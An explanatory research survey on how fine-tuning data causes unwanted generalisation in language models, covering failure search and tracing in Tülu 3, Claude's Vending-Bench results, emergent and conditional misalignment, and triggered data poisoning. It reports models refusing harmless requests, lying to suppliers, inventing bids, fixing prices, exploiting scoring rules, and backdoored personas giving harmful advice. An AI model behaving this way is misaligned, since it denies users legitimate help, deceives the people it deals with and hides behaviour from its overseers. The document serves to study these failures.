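Developers often learn about such failures only after release, when many people use the model in ways nobody tested. Murray and colleagues built a search program, SURF, to find them sooner. It needs only the model's answers, so it works on models whose parameters and data are private:

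1. A researcher describes the failure to look for, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. The program picks up to five prompt features, at first at random. A feature might be "the query is in Russian" or "the query is about cars".
3. A language model writes a prompt with all of these features, and the model under test answers it.
4. Another language model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure.
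5. The program keeps the prompts with the highest scores and picks their features more often in the next round.

A feature's weight is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it. If a feature appears in two kept prompts with scores of 90 and 70, its weight is 160, and the program picks it twice as often as a feature that appears in only one kept prompt, with a score of 80. A round typically tries 360 prompts, and the scores level off after 5 to 15 rounds. Because each run settles on different kinds of prompt, Murray and colleagues usually did 15 runs in parallel.

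They then counted how many of the 75 prompts from each search had led to a failure. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |
| Ignoring distress or other needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
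| Contradicting a user who is right | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Unneeded code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Unneeded mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |

These percentages describe prompts found by search, not ordinary use. At typical settings, a search tries between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts to end up with 75. The 100% for GPT-5.1 means that the search found 75 harmless requests that the model refused. It does not measure how often users make such requests.

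The figures for mathematics were low for every model, either because models handle it more reliably or because the search was worse at finding failures there. Tülu 3 may look worse than it should compared with the others, because the list of prompt features came from its training data.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help write an ordinary PHP function for buying vouchers and warned that the request was dangerous and probably illegal. When given a short list of activities for sunny, rainy and snowy days, GPT-5.1 turned it into a Python program.

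### Do the failures repeat?

A search through tens of thousands of prompts could turn up some that failed only by chance. To check, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to every version. Except for mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. The failures are therefore repeatable, at least for prompts close to the ones the search found.

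Haiku's trouble with sums also persisted across many rewordings, though in no clear pattern. When asked each question 20 times, it always answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". It wrongly rejected most small sums of the form "Is 5+8=13?", but the exceptions included sums that added a number to itself. Sonnet 4.5 made the same mistake less consistently.

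The tests mostly used the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before a conversation. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude, they found far fewer failures, and those they found were less repeatable. People who use Claude through Anthropic's app are therefore probably less likely to see these failures than developers who call the model directly.

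These tests don't show where the failures came from. The judge's instructions for the search on contradicting users mention a suspicion that developers had overtrained models to resist hallucinations and conspiracy theories. That would fit Haiku's behaviour, but outsiders can't check it without Claude's training data.

### Tracing failures to Tülu 3's training data

Murray and colleagues could look for causes of unwanted behaviour in Tülu 3 because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published all of the model's post-training data, including about 940,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. Ai2 made Tülu 3 by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1.

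The tracing program TURF works backwards from a bad answer. A language model first describes the answer in short phrases, such as "provides extensive code examples", and picks out the ones most responsible for the failure. TURF then finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers and counts how often each feature appears in the prompts that went with them. The likely cue is the feature of the failing prompt that appears most often in those training prompts.

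| What Tülu 3 does | Likely cue | What its training data contains |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a language question with code | Formal words such as "elucidate" | About 2,000 uses of "elucidate", 85% of them in one coding set |
| Claims that Ai2 made other companies' models | A question about who made a model | 220 prompts about Tülu 3's own identity |
| Refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13 | The name of the phone | Several refusals to give technical details of that phone |
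| Makes up the output of mathematical software | LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas | A mathematics set with many LaTeX prompts and many answers that use the software |
| Gives one-word answers to logic problems | Headings such as "Context:" | Data-extraction tasks that ask for a yes or a no |

(A keyword search was enough to trace the iPhone refusals.)

The LaTeX case shows how closely a format can identify a set. One mathematics set, numinamath, supplied 6.8% of the fine-tuning data. LaTeX appeared in 23% of its prompts but in only 0.07% of those in the other mathematics sets. Even if those other sets held ten times as many prompts, about 97% of the mathematics prompts with LaTeX would come from numinamath:

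0.23 / (0.23 + 10 × 0.0007) = 0.97

LaTeX therefore almost identifies the set. In the set, 65% of answers use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run sympy, so it sometimes makes up the result. Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions from a different mathematics collection without changing their meaning. Tülu 3 then used sympy 50% more, and its accuracy fell because the made-up results were often wrong. The habit persisted even after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

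In a similar test, they rewrote 1,500 logic problems in the style of the data-extraction tasks, without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another open model, Qwen2-7B, hardly changed, so the new style had not simply made the problems harder. A model's benchmark score can therefore depend partly on whether the benchmark's format resembles one of the model's training sets.

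Tülu 3's identity prompts are the clearest example of a very small set of training examples having a wide effect. They made up about 0.02% of the fine-tuning data, but the model also named Ai2 as the maker of other companies' models. A few examples can be enough to teach this behaviour because it is a single simple association, like the triggered behaviour in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

### Changing the data to test the cause

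TURF finds correlations, but a feature that often accompanies a behaviour may not cause it. Murray and colleagues therefore trained new models on altered versions of the data.

The first example is a harmless habit of Tülu 3, which often ends its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The training data has more than 100,000 examples of this, and when a problem has parts numbered 1 and 2, the answer contains the phrase 93% of the time. Models trained on the same problems without the phrase never used it. Models trained on a mixture of both versions used the phrase more often when more of the examples contained it, so they had learned roughly how common it was.

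The other main experiment was about contradicting users. Ai2 had included a set of about 11,000 prompts, called coconot, to teach the model to challenge users' premises and flatter them less. About 250 of the prompts asked when someone had invented something they had not, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers corrected the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to make such corrections, but it also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when asked when he did.

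Murray and colleagues varied the number of these false questions and also added true ones with correct answers. Both using fewer false questions and adding true ones made the model deny fewer true inventions. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so reducing the side effect preserved most of the intended behaviour. Adding true questions seems the better remedy, since it teaches the model where the correction applies and doesn't require the developer to discard any data.

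The 250 questions were only part of the cause. When the researchers removed the coconot set and varied only the invention questions, the model denied fewer true inventions overall. The rest of coconot had evidently made it more likely to contradict people in general. Testing one added set alone can therefore miss an effect that appears only when that set is combined with another.

Tülu 3 also denied true inventions less often when other exchanges came before the question, even if those exchanges were themselves examples of rejection. This is probably because the training examples were single short questions, so a longer conversation looked less like them. The same effect may be part of why system prompts helped Claude.

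The retraining experiments stopped after supervised fine-tuning. In the versions of Tülu 3 that Ai2 saved at later stages, preference training and reinforcement learning made some learned habits stronger and others weaker, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them. Ai2 trained models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same fine-tuning data, and all three picked up the habits that Murray and colleagues measured, though the smallest did so most consistently.

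Ai2 chose all these sets deliberately, but only some resemble rare, out-of-domain data. A general assistant has no single target domain, and Tülu 3 is meant to do mathematics, so numinamath is neither rare nor out-of-domain. The identity prompts and coconot come closer, because they make up only about 0.02% and 1.2% of the data and each teaches a behaviour that the rest mostly doesn't. Both sets taught what Ai2 wanted, but what their prompts had in common also led to unwanted behaviour. A set close to the target domain can cause the same problem.

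### Goblins in ChatGPT

A developer can trace a model's habit to its source using training records that outsiders don't have. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

Much of this came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Per response, the model therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often with the personality as without it.

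The cause was a reward that OpenAI used during reinforcement learning to score how well answers fitted the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy style, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by almost the same proportion without that prompt as with it.

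Training on reused answers may have spread the habit further. OpenAI uses some of a model's answers as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of the creatures.

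OpenAI added a reward for a style and did not intend the goblins, so this was not a case of deliberately added out-of-domain data. The reused answers put a small amount of odd text into later training, but OpenAI doesn't report comparing models trained with and without them, so it isn't clear how much they contributed.

### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, published with the model in May 2026, says that Anthropic had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, on business skills and on withstanding adversarial agents, such as a supplier that tries to cheat the model. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

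The card mentions this to explain the results of Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, manage stock and set prices. Its score is its final account balance. Anthropic reports results at two effort settings, which affect how much the model reasons before it acts.

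| Model | Final balance, maximum effort | Final balance, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

According to Anthropic, Andon Labs found no clear instances in the newer model, Opus 4.8, of the troubling conduct that earlier Claude models had shown in the simulation. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 earned less because scammers deceived it more easily and it was worse at negotiating.

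Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Earlier models had lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, but Andon Labs found no such deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8.

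Opus 4.8's conduct improved less than Anthropic's summary suggests. Andon Labs still saw it fix prices with competitors, although less often than earlier models did. When it declined to do something unethical, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, more often gave ethical reasons.

The missing training probably doesn't explain the whole drop in earnings, either. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. It therefore filled its working memory sooner and compressed its notes more than twice as often, which Andon Labs suspects made it forget things. At high effort, Opus 4.8 used far fewer tokens, and its balance was 27% below Opus 4.7's, compared with 73% below at maximum effort. The smaller gap is probably the better estimate of the business training's effect, though the models also differ in other ways.

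Opus 4.8 was also more honest than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's other tests. It was overconfident a tenth as often on one test, and on another it was the first Claude model that never reported flawed results uncritically. Anthropic doesn't attribute these gains to the removal of the business training, and the scores alone aren't enough evidence to do so.

Opus 4.8 also had some worse results than Opus 4.7. In one test, attackers hid instructions in what a model saw while it operated a computer. With reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 7.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.5% against Opus 4.7. Losing practice against adversarial agents might make a model easier to manipulate in this way, but Anthropic doesn't draw that connection. In a similar test with web pages, Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7, though the attackers had developed those attacks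 against Opus 4.7.

### What private training data leaves unknown

Anthropic added the business training on purpose and then traced a side effect to it, so the case fits the pattern of an addition that changes behaviour elsewhere. But it's unclear whether the training was rare, because Anthropic's training mix is proprietary and the card doesn't give the component's size or its share of the training. The training was also arguably aimed at part of the target domain, since running a business is one of the things customers want Claude to do.

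Anthropic discusses the component as one of its training environments, a term that usually means simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, rather than texts for it to imitate. If lying to a simulated supplier earned a higher reward, the model learned dishonesty directly, as Kutasov and colleagues had warned could happen when cheating is rewarded. The dishonesty would be a much stranger side effect if the tasks rewarded only honest bargaining. Laboratory experiments have produced broad misbehaviour from narrow sets of bad examples, but Anthropic doesn't say in the card whether this training contained any.

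Anthropic also doesn't explain in the card how it established the link. The Tülu 3 experiments show how the models changed as the researchers altered the data, but Anthropic says only that the training contributed to the dishonesty. It doesn't say how much, or separate the effect of training for business skills from that of training for resistance to adversarial agents. Anthropic's conclusion may well be right, since it can inspect the training and compare versions of the model, but outsiders can't check it.

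Evidence from later models doesn't settle the question. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that deceptive negotiation partly returned in Claude Fable 5, released after Opus 4.8. Fable 5 falsely told one supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, though the difference could be due to chance. Yet Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every effort setting, so a model can be dishonest without being especially good at business.

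In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it was already working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model ethical. Outside tests can't show whether that training was used in the later models, or whether their dishonesty came from something else.

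## A minority of harmful or odd examples in fine-tuning

Developers can rarely be sure that they have removed every bad example from a fine-tuning set. On ordinary tests, a few bad examples among thousands of good ones often seem to do little harm. But a model that passes those tests can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad examples, and in some experiments adding good data made a hidden behaviour stronger.

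### Insecure code and old bird names

Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw (*The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, Quanta Magazine, 2025). Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, wrote that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband bake him muffins containing antifreeze. The researchers, who discovered this by accident, named it emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

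The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without this training almost never did. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave such answers less often, and GPT-4o mini did so only when asked for code. According to The Decoder, models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found more misalignment on all six benchmarks. The largest increase was 23.1 percentage points, on deception. It also notes that earlier researchers had found no such effect from insecure code in the open model Qwen3-32B, so susceptibility varies between models.

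Odd data can have broad effects without being harmful. Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird's name with one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use, such as "Arctic Yager". *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. GPT-4.1 took on a 19th-century persona that also appeared in answers to questions unrelated to birds. The effect was much weaker in an open model and not significant in Qwen3-8B. Researchers have since automated the search for such datasets, as in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026).

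The insecure code and the bird names were tiny datasets compared with the models' earlier training data, but each made up the whole of the last training stage. A developer who overlooks some bad examples would instead be fine-tuning on a mixture of good and bad ones.

### Poisonous recipes among ordinary ones

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested such mixtures. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 20% of the data. They then asked the model eight general questions and a version of each about fish or the sea.

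The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making quick money in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about guests at a seafood dinner. These three questions were selected from eight, so they don't give an overall average, but the rates rose with the share of poisonous recipes in the training data. On TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test unrelated to fish, the model did as well as the original GPT-4o.

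Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment because it appears only when the prompt contains a cue from the bad examples. Such a cue can lead the model to give harmful advice or express extreme views on subjects the training data didn't cover.

Their other mixtures combined the original insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, so the good and bad examples looked nothing alike. They asked the models the same questions with and without a system prompt that told them to format their answers as a Python string. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the prompt and less than 0.4% without it. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 31.2% with the prompt and less than 2.1% without it.

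The bounds for ordinary questions held even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, so a little good data was enough to make a mostly bad dataset look safe. Under the coding prompt, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 25.0% at 90% insecure code, and cutting the share to 20% lowered the rate by only about a tenth. The same cut lowered GPT-4.1's rate more, from 43.3% to 31.2%. Some misalignment remained under the coding prompt even with 5% insecure code.

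The order of training made a larger difference. Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations. Under the coding prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, and only to two of the eight questions. That rate was about a fiftieth of the rate for a mixture with 20% insecure code, even though insecure code made up roughly 38% of the examples across both stages. Good data seems to reduce misalignment much more when it comes at the end than when it is mixed in, although some misalignment remained that the ordinary questions hardly revealed.

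### Instructions that excuse the bad examples

Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, keeps the bad examples but adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. This is meant to make the model associate the behaviour with the instruction and behave well when the instruction is absent. Anthropic has used it in training Claude.

Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on a dataset with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner, and 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for answers in an unusual format. GPT-4.1 trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the prompt asked for that format. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time when the instruction was absent.

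But with the instruction present, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back. Fewer than 3% of the training examples were about Hitler, and none of the answers had to be harmful on its own.

Inoculation works better when the training data resembles the model's own behaviour. After fine-tuning on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 21.6% of the time under the original instruction when another model had written the answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. Anthropic's use is closer to the second case, because in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own attempts.

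### Clean data that strengthens the effect

In all these experiments, good data at least reduced the misalignment that ordinary questions could reveal. Clarke and colleagues, however, found cases in which a model learned almost nothing from a set of examples until they added good data of the same kind. They called this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

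In their main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They then trained another copy of the model on the resulting lists, which contained no German words, without giving it the German instruction. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up traits this way from apparently unrelated data, a phenomenon called subliminal learning.

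A model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. Clarke and colleagues then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on this mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt contained the name Michael, and never when it contained a different name or no name.

They call the examples that carry the trait "poisoned" and the added examples "clean". The table shows the same pattern in three other experiments. The trigger is the name Michael in the first two rows, an inoculation prompt in the third, and a white patch in the corner of the image in the last.

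| Behaviour | Poisoned data only, with trigger | Clean data included, with trigger | Clean data included, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Shows a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most about 6% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Classifies other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The persona came from 600 examples that answered Michael with outdated bird names from Audubon's book. The 20,000 clean examples answered other users with names from the same book that are still in use. An automated judge scored the answers leniently. In a related set of runs with another model, a person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted as showing the persona and found a coherent one in only 55.5%. The rest contained scraps of old-fashioned language, but these too appeared only in answers to Michael. The 71.9% is therefore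 probably too high as a measure of the full persona, though the name clearly had an effect.

The misaligned answers came from a model trained on tasks in which the assistant exploits the scoring rule, for example by filling a definition with keywords. Here, clean examples replaced 80% of the poisoned ones instead of being added to them. Before this training, the model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time by this measure, so the increase is much less striking than for German.

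In the image experiment, the researchers trained a small network on 500 patched pictures of the digits 0 to 4, all mislabelled as 7. The network nearly always classified these digits as 7 when they had the patch, whether or not the training included clean data. Without clean data, it rarely did the same with a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9, which the researchers had never mislabelled. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch made the error spread to those digits.

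With the total fixed at 30,000 number lists, the rate of German answers was highest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned. The rate was zero when none or all of the lists were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the 30% mixture reached only 36.7% and the peak was at 35% poisoned, so the height and position of the peak are both uncertain. A developer who tested only the poisoned lists would have seen no German answers and concluded that the lists were harmless.

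### Training length, triggers and unrelated data

To test whether the German answers came from the extra training steps that more clean data usually brings, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture had taken. It still never answered in German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, it did so at most 4.0% of the time.

In the bird-name experiment, the number of outdated names was cut from 600 to 100 while the total number of examples and steps stayed the same. The persona rate in Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model, fell from 77.3% to 7.7%. Clean data and long training are therefore not enough for a high persona rate if there are too few poisoned examples. Every run in the misalignment and digit experiments had the same number of steps, so training length can't explain those results.

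The German answers depended on the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed all names from the number prompts, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%.

When unrelated general instructions and answers replaced all the clean lists, the model never answered in German. In one mixture, replacing only half of the lists lowered the rate of German answers from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers.

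The bird experiment gave a similar result. The persona almost disappeared when the clean data consisted of general instructions, and it appeared most often when the clean data gave modern names for the same birds. With 4% outdated names, Qwen3-8B showed the persona 60.1% of the time with those modern names and 39.8% of the time when the clean data used other names from Audubon's book. In the image experiment, adding 9,000 more correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the error rate to 6.2%, although the number of extra images was the same.

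The misalignment experiment is a partial exception. The rate was 15.7% with clean answers to the same kind of task, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with school mathematics problems. General instructions may have been similar enough to those short everyday tasks to provide some contrast. Even so, adding unrelated text to a suspicious dataset seems less likely to strengthen a hidden behaviour than adding good examples of the same task.

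### Credit for the task or for the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. Each poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). The data therefore do not show which of them goes with the trait, and the regression splits the weight between them.

Suppose each poisoned example carries one unit of the trait. Let *t* be the credit that goes to the task and *m* the credit that goes to the name. If the clean examples closely match the poisoned ones, the best values of *t* and *m* minimise

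P × (1 − t − m)² + C × t² + 50 × t² + 1,500 × m²

P is the number of poisoned examples and C the number of clean ones. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, and the second is the error on the clean examples, which contain the task but not the trait. The other two terms are the penalties, with constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration. Credit for the name is penalized 30 times as heavily because a name is a much weaker feature than a whole task, so the model has to change more to get the same effect from it.

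The table gives the solution for 5,000 poisoned examples.

| Clean examples | Credit for the task (t) | Credit for the name (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 of the same kind | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 of the same kind | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 of the same kind | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 unrelated | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Without clean examples, which show the task without the trait, the model associates the trait almost entirely with the task because that link is easier to learn. It then doesn't show the trait when asked about the weather, even if the user is called Michael. Each clean example makes the task a worse predictor of the trait. With 100,000 of them, the model mostly associates the trait with the name instead, and shows it in any conversation that mentions Michael. Adding unrelated examples has no effect because they contain neither the task nor the name.

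The formula also implies that with only 400 poisoned examples, *m* could not exceed 0.21, however many clean examples the developer added. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones but began to answer in German with about 500. This resembles the result from Souly and colleagues, since the number of poisoned examples mattered as well as their share.

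Measurements of the model's activations fit this account. Clarke and colleagues measured how far an instruction to answer in German shifts Qwen3-8B's activations. Training only on poisoned lists moved the activations in the same direction by about 14% of that distance for Michael and 7% for other names, which was too little to change the language of the answers. When the training mixture also included clean data, they moved by about 82% for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

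The regression does not explain several results. Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data, although the formula predicts almost no effect for any number of lists. The choice of optimiser also mattered. During full fine-tuning, Gemma first learned the German behaviour and then lost it in six of nine runs. Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models and one tiny image classifier, so it isn't known how common the effect is in large models.

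The effect doesn't occur with every kind of bad data, either. They found no sign of it with risky financial advice, because Qwen3-8B became misaligned from the bad advice alone. Similarly, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice with a trigger and no harmless data. The model was misaligned 22.8% of the time with the trigger and 0% without it, and adding harmless data changed little. So a model can sometimes learn to depend on a trigger without harmless data for contrast.

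Contrasting examples can also be useful, as with the true questions about inventions that Murray and colleagues added to Tülu 3's training data. Such examples teach a model when to show a behaviour, whether or not the developer wants that behaviour.

### Personas or ordinary features

The regression explains how a trait becomes attached to a trigger, but not why training on insecure code would lead a model to praise Nazis. In the best-known explanation, reported by Quanta Magazine, OpenAI researchers proposed that a model learns many personas in pretraining and that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens one marked by immoral or toxic speech.

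*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes a more general version, the persona selection model. In this view, post-training selects one character for the assistant from those the model has already learned. An assistant that puts security flaws into code without warning the user is probably malicious, so training on such answers favours a malicious character. Two control experiments by Betley and colleagues fit this explanation. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, showed no broad misalignment on ordinary questions.

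Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for these personas inside four open models by comparing them before and after fine-tuning on bad data. Features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation had become stronger. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering a misaligned model in the opposite direction nearly restored its original behaviour. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found stories of villains and domination.

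A prompt can have a similar effect without training. Berczi, Kim and colleagues put harmless facts from Hitler's biography into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). After about ten facts, the model began to identify itself as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The parameters hadn't changed, so the model must already have been able to produce this character.

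A change inside a model is not always evidence of a bad persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared training on a mixture of four kinds of bad data with training on a mixture of four kinds of harmless data. On one of its measures, the bad mixture changed the model by 128 nats (a unit based on the logarithm of probability) and the harmless one by 115. About 90% of the bad mixture's effect could therefore come from training on varied data of any kind.

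Some researchers think the explanation does not need personas. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines how similar the training examples and test questions already are in the original model's internal representations. If they are similar, a change that fits the examples will also affect answers to the questions, much as Kaplan and colleagues' model answered differently about real cities after learning about an invented one. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, gives a geometric account of why small, local changes to a large model can alter unrelated behaviour.

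The regularity of the spread fits this view. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how strongly models learned a narrow behaviour and how far it spread to another domain. For each pair of domains, the two rates, after a standard transformation, lay close to a single line across model families, sizes and common training settings. Changing those settings or adding regularisation therefore generally couldn't reduce the spread without also weakening the narrow behaviour.

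Another proposal, from *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, is that fine-tuning undoes OpenAI's controls and brings GPT-4o closer to a pretrained model that merely predicts text. But Betley and colleagues found that their model gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models fine-tuned not to refuse harmful requests did, so the loss of refusals can't be the whole explanation.

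Conditional misalignment does not fit the simplest persona account well, in which fine-tuning gives the assistant one bad character. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 after training it on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. It behaved well on ordinary questions but was misaligned 7.1% of the time when the prompt resembled those requests. Models trained on secure code had misalignment rates near zero on both kinds of prompt. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn conditional personas, each linked to cues in the prompt, while its general behaviour also changes. The original insecure-code model's misalignment rate rose from 20% to 65% when prompts evoked programming, so it showed both changes even though its training data had not been diluted.

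The personas that Vetter and colleagues manipulated are themselves features, so explanations based on personas and on ordinary features are compatible. Ordinary feature learning seems sufficient to explain why a behaviour depends on a cue, since even a digit classifier with no personas can learn a trigger from contrasting examples. Personas plausibly explain why the behaviour that follows the cue is so broad, because pretraining text often shows the same character behaving badly in many ways.

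### What dilution does achieve

Dilution can remove most misalignment from conversations that don't resemble the bad data. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, and 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 general instructions to the training data lowered this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%. They didn't add a trigger in these runs, but the subject of finance might act as one, and the general questions weren't designed to test that.

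In similar runs with 6,000 bad examples and an arbitrary tag as the trigger, the model was misaligned about 40% of the time with the tag and at most 3.6% of the time without it. The 30,000 good examples therefore helped less when the prompt contained the tag.

Broad misalignment also seems to disappear before the narrow behaviour that caused it. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) diluted four misaligned models by combining the parameters of each with a small module trained on something harmless, instead of changing the training data. At every level of dilution, the models kept no more of their broad misalignment than of the narrow behaviour, and at medium levels they kept significantly less. A developer who tested such a model only with general questions could conclude that it was safe when it still gave bad medical advice.

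Diluting the data also makes it harder to find out what a model was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, using only the first few tokens of unrelated web pages. The differences often revealed the subject of the training data. An automated investigator given this information identified at least the broad subject or purpose of the training for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an investigator that could only question the models, up to 50 times.

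Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards baking all the time. They mixed general web text into 40,000 documents that taught small models false facts. Adding one part web text to ten parts of these documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal parts the investigator generally failed. But mixing in web text also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the false facts less well.

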